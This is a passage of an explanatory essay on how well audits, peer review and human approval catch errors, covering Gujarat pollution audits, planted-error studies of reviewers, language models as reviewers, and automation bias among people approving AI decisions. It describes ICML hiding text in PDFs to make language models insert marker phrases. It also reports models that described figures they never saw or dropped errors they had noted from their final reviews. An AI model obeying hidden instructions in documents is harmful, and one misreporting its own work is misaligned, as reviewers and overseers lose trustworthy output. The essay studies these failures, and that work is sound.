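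The emissions result is less secure than the result on false reports. The researchers excluded half of the plants from this comparison because they were also part of a separate experiment on inspections, leaving only 236 before some closed or dropped out. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine because those plants had records of violations, but the true effect could well be nearer the lower figure.

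Under both systems, around 30% of plants filed no audit report in each of the two years, so better auditors could not help with them. These plants failed to file even though the law allowed the board to close them for it.

### What the package does not reveal

The plants in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment shows that the changes worked as a package, but not that it matters who chooses the auditor or who pays. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not expect to measure the effect of each change separately.

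At the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, though something else might have changed that month. The bonus cannot explain the whole difference between the systems, because auditors in the new one were already reporting higher readings in the first year.

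The other clue comes from auditors in the old system, who seem to have reported more accurately after one of their plants was back-checked, even though their clients still chose and paid them. The researchers call this evidence tentative. If it is right, the fear of a second measurement can make auditors more honest without any change in who hires them.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who got a higher fee but no back-checks could keep the money and go on inventing readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover a real audit. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants could choose lenient auditors. These arguments are persuasive, but they are based on economic reasoning that the experiment did not test.

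It also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors and back-checkers might get to know each other and start to collude.

### More inspections by the same regulator

The plants neither choose nor pay the board's own inspectors, so the inspectors are already independent in that sense. If independence were all that mattered, more frequent inspections should reduce pollution a good deal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this in the separate experiment on inspections. They divided 960 plants into two equal groups and doubled the inspection rate in one. The board had to choose at random which plants in that group got the extra visits.

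The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that plants had received about 1.2 inspections each in the year before the study, and that around 40% had received fewer than the rules prescribed. But doubling the inspection rate raised compliance only slightly. Officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections were the extra ones, so they were not singling out those reports to ignore.

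The researchers blame the weak effect on poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited the ones it suspected most up to ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the board usually punished. In the researchers' simulations, an inspection targeted by the board cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

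That figure depends on a model in which the board chooses targets to cut pollution as much as possible. Officials who took bribes would use the same freedom to avoid the worst plants. Even in this favourable case, the researchers found that the board had poor information about which plants were dirty, so honest audits could help it decide where to send inspectors.

The two experiments randomised different things, so their findings about randomness don't conflict. A regulator could sensibly assign auditors by lottery, which stops plants from picking lenient ones, and still send its inspectors to the plants it suspects. Inspecting plants at random would ignore what the regulator knows about them.

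### Evidence from other markets

The history of bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it too began charging issuers in 1974, and then its ratings rose to match. They rose mainly for bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. The study does not show which ratings were more accurate. The change was also not an experiment, but the comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that Standard & Poor's ratings rose simply because the bonds had become safer.

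Clothing and electronics brands often require audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and either the brand or the factory pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. Nobody re-inspected the factories to check these audits, so fewer reported violations could mean a better factory rather than a worse audit. Factories confident enough to buy their own audits may well have had fewer violations.

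Financial auditing has something like a back-check. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, re-examines a selection of company audits each year. A deficiency in its most serious category means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still be correct. Inspectors found such deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%.

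These rates show that auditors often sign without enough evidence even when they know a regulator may inspect their files. They probably overstate how often this happens, since the PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky. They also cannot show the effect of client payment, because the companies paid for all of these audits.

### What can be said for auditors whom clients choose

Defenders of the usual arrangement argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. The economist Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large audit firms have the most to lose because a scandal over one client could drive away hundreds of others. The four largest firms' lower deficiency rate fits this argument, though those firms can also afford more specialists and better training.

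Arthur Andersen was one of the largest audit firms in the world when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000. Enron collapsed the next year. Andersen lost clients as a result and stopped auditing public companies in 2002, but by then Enron's investors had already lost their money.

The effect of an auditor's reputation also depends on what its customers want. Investors want an accurate auditor, but a polluting plant may want a lenient one, and auditors who want a good name among such plants will write worse reports. The researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, but too few plants wanted accuracy to keep auditors honest.

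Another defence is that an auditor who stays with a client learns where to look. Duflo and colleagues accept this for complex companies and suggest assigning their financial auditors for more than a year at a time. The factory audits suggest that familiarity can also make audits less effective, although a returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory had fixed some of them. US law lets a company keep its audit firm but requires the partner in charge to change every five years, which is meant to keep the firm's knowledge of the client while bringing in someone new.

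Independence is also of little use to an auditor who lacks access or skill. In Gujarat the auditors knew which pollutants to measure and where, and the plants had to let them in. Few checks are that simple. A randomly assigned, well-paid auditor at Boeing would still have needed to learn that MCAS had changed and to understand what one faulty sensor could make it do. Back-checks are also harder in such cases, because no instrument can measure whether a design is safe.

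### Which kinds of independence have support

The best-supported feature is having someone independent repeat some of the auditor's work, with consequences for the auditor. It was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, and evidence from within the experiment suggests that it mattered. Evidence from bond ratings and factory audits supports having someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, though neither was an experiment. Random assignment has been shown to work only as part of the Gujarat package. Gujarat's old system included auditor qualifications, workload limits and compulsory rotation of audit firms, so these do not guarantee honest reports, although the reports might have been even worse without them.

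In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be registered and assigned at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that random assignment will stop plants from choosing a lenient auditor, but that auditors who don't expect anyone to repeat their measurements can still invent the readings.

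## What does peer review catch, and what have language models changed?

In **peer review**, a journal or conference sends a submitted paper to a few other researchers in the field, usually anonymous and unpaid, who advise on whether to publish it. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney again, but a journal editor has nothing similar to compare with a reviewer's report, because nobody knows how many errors a manuscript contains. To find out how many errors reviewers catch, experimenters have put known faults, called **planted errors**, into papers before sending them out.

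### How many planted errors reviewers find

Some of the best-known tests took place at the BMJ, a British medical journal. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), researchers took a paper the journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Some had to sign their reports, some did not know who had written the paper, and one group did not know it was taking part in a study. None of these conditions significantly changed how many weaknesses the reviewers found, although those who did not know who had written the paper were less likely to recommend rejection.

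Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, tested 607 BMJ reviewers. They sent every reviewer the same three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper helped only slightly.

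These counts may understate what reviewers noticed. A former BMJ editor cited an eight-error test, apparently the one from 1998, as evidence that peer review does not work. Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor of primary care who had been one of the reviewers, wrote to Times Higher Education to disagree, as did Wells. She had listed three fatal flaws, said that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more flaws if the journal wanted, but it never asked her to. Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor to reject a paper, but a reviewer who stops there scores only three out of eight.

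In the 2008 results, reviewers who rejected a paper found more errors than those who did not. Over 60% of those who rejected it noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with under 40% of the others. This limits how many of the missed errors can be explained by reviewers stopping once they had grounds for rejection, because those who did not reject the paper should then have found more.

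Some reviewers also did much better than others. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers and peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors each reviewer found in the first paper. If all the reviewers had been equally good and chance alone had decided which errors each of them noticed, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4.

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. Three reviewers who each find 29% of the errors would together find about 64% if every error were equally hard to notice. In practice they would find fewer, because they tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones. A paper with nine major errors is unusually easy to reject, since a reviewer needs to find only one or two of them. If a paper had a single serious error, a reviewer who finds 29% of errors would miss it 71% of the time.

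Training reviewers has not been shown to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise. In the one trial that recorded time, trained and untrained reviewers both spent a little under two hours on a paper.

Evidence from real errors looks similar. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites the worst result, from an experiment at a major machine learning conference where one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, could identify certain flaws. The reviewers' rate of about 1% is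 so far below the BMJ's that the flaw may have been unusually well hidden, so it would be unwise to treat the rate as typical of the field.

### Papers that nobody really reviewed

The BMJ's reviewers read the papers, but the journalist John Bohannon showed that some journals skip even that step. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), he sent 304 open-access journals versions of a made-up paper claiming that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. Its experiments had flaws that any competent reviewer should have noticed.

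By the time Bohannon published his results in Science, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. About 60% of these decisions showed no sign of review. Of the 106 journals that appeared to review the paper, 70% accepted it. Reviewers at only 36 journals pointed out any of its scientific problems, and editors at 16 of those accepted it anyway.

The hoax tested the conduct of journals more than the skill of reviewers. Bohannon did not submit to subscription journals, so he could not show that open-access journals were worse. He also took part of his sample from a list of publishers already suspected of charging authors for little or no review.

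**Paper mills** exploit weak journals. These businesses sell researchers authorship of papers, often with invented data, and some also arrange the reviews. Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021, retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, according to Nature. Most had appeared in special issues run by guest editors, which let paper mills install their own people as editors and reviewers.

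Many of these papers had reviews on file, so their formal oversight looked complete. Volunteers who hunt for faked research and the publisher's investigators found the problem by looking for patterns across many papers, such as the same reviewers turning up repeatedly. Volunteers have also caught paper mills through odd phrases such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer", which come from software that disguises copied text.

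The number of retractions does not show how often peer review catches fake papers, because it leaves out the fakes that honest reviewers rejected and those that nobody has found yet, and it may include some papers that reported sound work. But asking reviewers to be more careful will not help when paper mills supply the reviewers.

### Why disagreement is a different problem

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. One of the largest, NeurIPS, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers, and about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had rerun its review process. Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, quote these figures from a report by the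 organisers, who found them consistent with the first experiment in 2014.

The two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees that each picked 23% at random would disagree on 35% of the papers (2 × 0.23 × 0.77). The real committees disagreed less often than that, so they did better than a lottery, though perhaps by less than authors would hope.

This measures consistency, but two committees can agree and both be wrong, as when they accept a paper because neither noticed that a result was invented. They can also find every error in a paper and still disagree about whether its idea is interesting enough to publish. Most good papers probably fall into a middle group where the decision depends on taste. Two organisers of the 2014 experiment followed up its papers seven years later and concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers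 but bad at identifying strong ones.

### More papers, and reviews written by models

The number of papers to review has grown quickly. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. It now requires many authors to review other papers as a condition of submitting their own. In 2026, about 17,300 reviewers wrote more than 90,000 reviews for its main track, about five each.

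Other fields report similar pressure. Bogner and Verdecchia surveyed 120 reviewers in software engineering, and more than 90% said that a high workload kept them from writing better reviews. Eighty-two said that other people's reviews were often shallow or very short, yet 103 rated their own as high or very high in quality. The survey probably attracted conscientious reviewers, but some of them were likely also overrating their own reviews.

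Many reviewers now use language models to cope with the workload. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026, a third large machine-learning conference. Emi's company, Pangram, sells software that detects AI-written text. The software classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in over half.

Pangram has a commercial interest in finding a lot of AI text, but it sensibly tested its software on ICLR reviews from 2022 as a control, and the software wrongly labelled none of them as fully AI-generated. This test cannot show how the software handles reviews that people wrote and then asked a model to polish, since hardly any reviews from 2022 were of that kind. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which five detectors often labelled such reviews as AI-written. ICLR said it would use detectors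 only to pick out suspicious reviews, and senior reviewers would then have to look for concrete problems such as false claims or invented references.

### A trap for reviewers

For 2026, ICML tried a different method, with two rules on reviewers' use of language models. The first banned them completely. The second let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban, but reviewers who strongly preferred the looser rule never had to work under the ban.

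The organisers then hid text in each paper's PDF that a language model would read but a person would not see, instructing the model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers had drawn the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. They calculated a 1 in 10,000 probability that the test would wrongly flag even one review written under the ban, and someone also checked every flagged review by hand.

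The organisers reported the results in a blog post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues). They found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model had used one, in 795 reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and the conference rejected the 497 papers connected with them. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed from the reviewer pool the 51 people who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

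The flagged reviews were about 1.5% of those written under the ban. This is a minimum, because the test mainly caught people who gave the whole PDF to a model and copied its answer. In the organisers' trials, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. But reviewers could also find the instruction themselves, or read about it publicly during almost all of the review period.

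Agarwal and colleagues made no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews. Some may have been better than what an overworked reviewer would have written alone. A reviewer who skimmed a paper without using a model could not have been caught. In terms of the inspection game, the conference introduced a real penalty for breaking the rule about models, but reviewers still faced almost no penalty for missing an error.

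### What changed when ICML allowed models

ICML also let Kim and colleagues test the effects of the two rules in a randomised experiment. They randomly chose 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule and moved them to reviewers working under the ban. The rest stayed under the looser rule, though some of their reviewers had also agreed to the ban.

| | Papers moved to the ban | Papers left under the looser rule |
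|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Average rating of review quality, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The first three differences are close to zero. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise reviewers, rated them slightly higher. About half the difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that people rate a review more highly when it is padded with text that adds no useful information.

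Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned a rule to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either, and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). This time the area chairs' ratings did not differ either.

In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban admitted using a model. Of the 425 under the looser rule, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% had used it in at least one way that the rule prohibited. Many blamed their workload or said they had been unsure what the rule allowed. The true rate of violations may well be higher, because the survey excluded people the conference had already caught and others may have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules.

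Pangram's software gave an even higher figure. It classed 52% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as written by a person, and the rest as having some AI involvement. The ban allowed spelling and grammar checkers, which may account for some of the difference.

### Why the experiment does not show that models are harmless

The experiment randomised the rule, but each reviewer chose whether to use a model. Some reviewers under the ban used models and some under the looser rule did not, so comparing the rules understates any effect that using a model has on a reviewer's scores.

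The amount of dilution depends on how much model use differed between the two groups. The survey suggests a gap of 69 percentage points. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by 0.69 gives a possible effect on scores of up to about 0.1 points in either direction, which is small. Pangram's software detected AI involvement in about 52% of reviews under the ban and 65% under the looser rule, a gap of only 13 percentage points between the randomised groups. With that gap, using a model could raise or lower a reviewer's score by up to about 0.55 points, which is large given that papers' average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7. Both calculations are rough because they assume that the rules affected scores only through the kind of use being measured.

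Kim and colleagues also did not measure how many errors the reviewers found. If a proof is wrong and reviewers under both rules miss it, they may well give the paper the same score, and the experiment would then show no difference between the rules. Area chairs rated the reviews, but Kim and colleagues point out that AI-written reviews may look better without being more accurate or useful.

An average also can't show whether the right papers were accepted. If NeurIPS had rerun its review process, it could have replaced half of its accepted papers and still accepted about the same number. Similarly, a rule about language models could make ICML's decisions better or worse without changing its 27% acceptance rate.

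The experiment is still useful to conference organisers because it suggests that replacing a ban like ICML's with limited permission would barely change average scores or acceptance rates. It also bears on Emi's finding that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Emi took this as a sign that reviewers were leaving the judgement to models, which tend to flatter. At ICML, reviewers under the looser rule used models more but gave the same papers almost the same scores as reviewers under the ban. Perhaps the ICLR reviewers who used models were more lenient to begin with. But ICML's looser rule did not allow fully AI-generated reviews, so both results may be right.

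About 41% of the reviewers under the looser rule said they had used a model to check whether a paper was technically correct, a use the rule neither allowed nor banned. Of the uses in the survey, this one seems the most likely to catch errors, if the models are good at finding them.

### How many errors models find

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Some were numbers in the abstract that contradicted a table, and others were conclusions that reversed the results. Two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims.

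Other results from the same study suggest that the models often produced text that merely resembled a review. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the model had never received. When given the figures as well, the models gave higher scores and found fewer errors. Human reviewers had given the rejected papers an average score of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group.

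Not all models score papers so generously. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 conference papers. On a 10-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B rated the ICLR 2025 papers 1.8 points above the human average, and GPT-5.4 rated them 0.5 points below it.

More recent models also find more errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 planted errors. GPT-5.5 found 71, while Reviewer3, a paid service designed to evaluate papers, found 30. The general-purpose models cost about four cents per error found, so cost is hardly a reason to avoid them.

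Language models differ widely in how well they catch errors in papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then gave three leading models the same instructions. The share of errors found differed by about 50 percentage points between models. They also ran the models on clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms. A conference that lets reviewers choose their own models therefore allows both very good and very poor checks.

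A system can detect an error and still fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system, a small model trained for reviewing, found 27% of the errors, and the others that used a much larger model found 15% to 21%. In some of its failures, the best system had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. These failures occur at the last link in the chain from the first section, and human reviewers who notice an error but decide not to raise it presumably fail in the same way.

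Models may do much worse on real errors than on planted ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a reviewing system on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and inserted 1,164 contradictions into conference papers. The system found over 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. Teo and colleagues then gave it papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of a mistake. The system identified the exact mistake in 16% of these, or 26% counting reviews that raised a similar concern.

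Part of the drop may have come from the subject matter, because the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, and the system was designed for machine learning. Planted errors can also be easy to spot. People who rated a sample of 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding text. Some benchmarks also include very small changes. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), for example, flips signs and changes subscripts. A reader can notice these changes within a single equation, while a real mistake in a proof may depend on an assumption made ten pages earlier.

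GPT-5.5's 71% can't be fairly compared with the BMJ reviewers' 29%, because the errors and the fields were different. The BMJ reviewers also had to judge the whole paper, with limited time and no pay. A fair comparison would require giving people and models the same papers and the same task, and counting false alarms for both.

### Models that comment on the review

Conferences can also use models to improve what human reviewers write. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 that covered more than 20,000 reviews. A model read some of the reviews and sent private suggestions to the reviewers, for example when a comment was vague or the reviewer seemed to have misunderstood the paper. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and people who did not know which version they were reading judged them more informative.

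This trial is better evidence than the ICML experiment that models can help, because the researchers randomised the help itself. The reviewer also had to read the paper and form an opinion before the model offered any suggestions. But nobody planted errors in the ICLR papers, so the trial does not show whether reviewers caught more errors. A review can become more informative by explaining more clearly which references are missing, and still overlook a mistake in the paper's central proof.

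If reviewers and models miss different errors, a paper should benefit from having both. A human reviewer who finds 29% of errors, the BMJ's figure, and a model that finds 71%, GPT-5.5's figure, would together find 79% if their misses were unrelated. This ignores the differences between the tests. If the reviewer relied on the model and stopped looking, they would find 71%, a small loss. With the models that Alharbi tested, which found 12%, the pair would find 37% if the reviewer kept looking and 12% if not.

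Reviewers who all rely on the same model are in effect one reviewer, like legislators who share a summary. If three reviewers each passed on the same model's list of errors, together they would find 71% of the errors with the best model and 12% with the worst. Either way, the editor would receive three reviews that appeared to agree.

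## When does human approval of AI decisions stop being a check?

A journal editor can compare several reviews of a paper, but in many organisations that use AI, only one person sees what the system proposes and approves or rejects it. If that person tends to accept whatever it proposes, nobody else is in a position to notice.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets welfare benefits. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over contrary evidence. Another article requires the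 organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 sets no detection rate or minimum review time. A supplier could provide a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and overseers might still catch very few faults. But the word "effectively" may give regulators grounds to ask for evidence that overseers find faults.

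They will have to wait to use it. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force that July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

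### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies require of people with research on what people can do. He concluded that people are generally bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad and often make matters worse when they override it. The policies still treat the human reviewer as a safeguard, which helps agencies justify systems that would otherwise look too unreliable or controversial to use. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

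Suppose an agency adopts a system that would wrongly cut off benefits to 100 families a year, and does so only because it can promise human review. The reviewers catch 20 of the errors, so 80 families still lose their benefits. The promise of review has made things worse if the old process wronged 30 families a year, even though the reviewers did some good, but the new system would be an improvement even without reviewers if the old process wronged 150. Green's argument that oversight legitimises bad systems therefore depends on what agencies would have done without oversight, which a survey of policies cannot establish.

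Defenders of human oversight reply that reviewers fail because organisations give them an impossible job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list what would make the job possible: skilled and motivated people, interfaces that show uncertainty and warn of failures, enough time, and clear responsibilities. They also divide oversight among several people. In their example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, a doctor reads each scan, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance.

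This is closer to Green's position than it looks. Gaube and colleagues cite him and accept that some oversight may not be humanly possible. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. He and Gaube's group still disagree, mostly about who should have to prove what, and when. A list of sensible conditions is not evidence that reviewers who work under them catch more faults, so Green's demand for evidence before adoption seems reasonable, especially given how reviewers perform in experiments.

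### How people follow a wrong machine

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that announced when they needed to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took that action about 65% of the time.

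The students were not pilots, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. But the group without the aid had the same gauges and missed almost nothing, so the students with the aid missed things because they had largely stopped looking at the gauges, not because the task was too hard.

A trial with doctors in Pakistan found the same tendency in 2025. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases, along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others 85%. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, so training did not make them immune. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

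Ordinary use may strengthen the habit. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. They argue that the gap grows because good results are frequent and serious failures are too rare to correct it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding in the first section that radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

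### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Outside the laboratory, the usual evidence of empty approval is a high approval rate or a short review time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program flagged tests and procedures that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials, often in batches. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

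At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each, the company would have needed more than 70 doctors working full time.

Cigna replied that the program sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it ran after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. This defends the program but does not show that the doctors examined anything, and at that speed they cannot have opened a patient's file. The denials may still have been mostly correct, because computers are good at comparing two codes. Finding out would require independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials against the patients' files. The number of successful appeals would be a poor measure, since Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

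### Approving 97% of requests

Programmers who use coding agents receive approval requests at a faster rate. These agents write programs and run commands on a computer, and many ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

That figure is almost useless as a measure of attention. With the letters from the first section (*p* for the share of faulty cases, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate), the approval rate is:

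1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the safe ones, perhaps because they want the job done differently. Users who caught every dangerous request would approve 96.9% of all requests, and users who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would approve 97.0%, a difference too small for a manager to notice.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured detection more directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

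This strongly suggests that the high approval rate hides a good deal of neglect, though the exact figure is uncertain. Anthropic was making the case for a feature that replaces these requests, so it stood to gain from a low number. The testers were not working on their own computers and had nothing to lose, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session could be due to fatigue, but unless the company chose the moment at random, testers who reached 50 requests may just have been people who click quickly.

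The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they do not approve everything by reflex. Plans are easier to read than commands and come up less often. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not show that they would catch a dangerous one. Researchers would learn the most by planting harmless test commands in people's real projects at random moments, then counting how often people refuse them and how often they refuse ordinary safe commands.

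Even that would cover only people who still see the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

### When the amount of code doubles

Programmers also approve finished work. A **pull request** is a proposed change to a program, and a colleague normally reviews it before merging it into the main version. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

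| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written comment in the review | 39% | 21% |
| Share approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. On those two measures, review was working as well as before.

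Reviewers were doing at least as much as before. Across the company, the number of pull requests that got a written comment rose by about two thirds, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. But the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. In the same month, an author's AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as their other pull requests, and drew about 9% more comments.

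The steady merge and revert rates could reflect neglect or good code, since a reviewer who approves without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong. The revert rate is some evidence that the code was good, and so is the finding that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-written change. But someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverts it, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss many defects, failures in service and code that will be hard to maintain. The company could learn more by having a second person closely review a random sample of approved changes, or by checking who reviewed the code behind a year's serious failures.

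Studies of other projects differ on how much scrutiny pull requests involving AI receive. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than pull requests from humans, even though they merged faster. Some of those comments may have come from software, as about half did at the company He and colleagues studied.

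Differences between contributors may explain part of the conflict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Contributors classed as "fleet operators" already worked with less review than most in early 2024, before agents were in use, when people reviewed only about 50% of their pull requests. That rate later fell below 30%.

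### Judging work that took many steps

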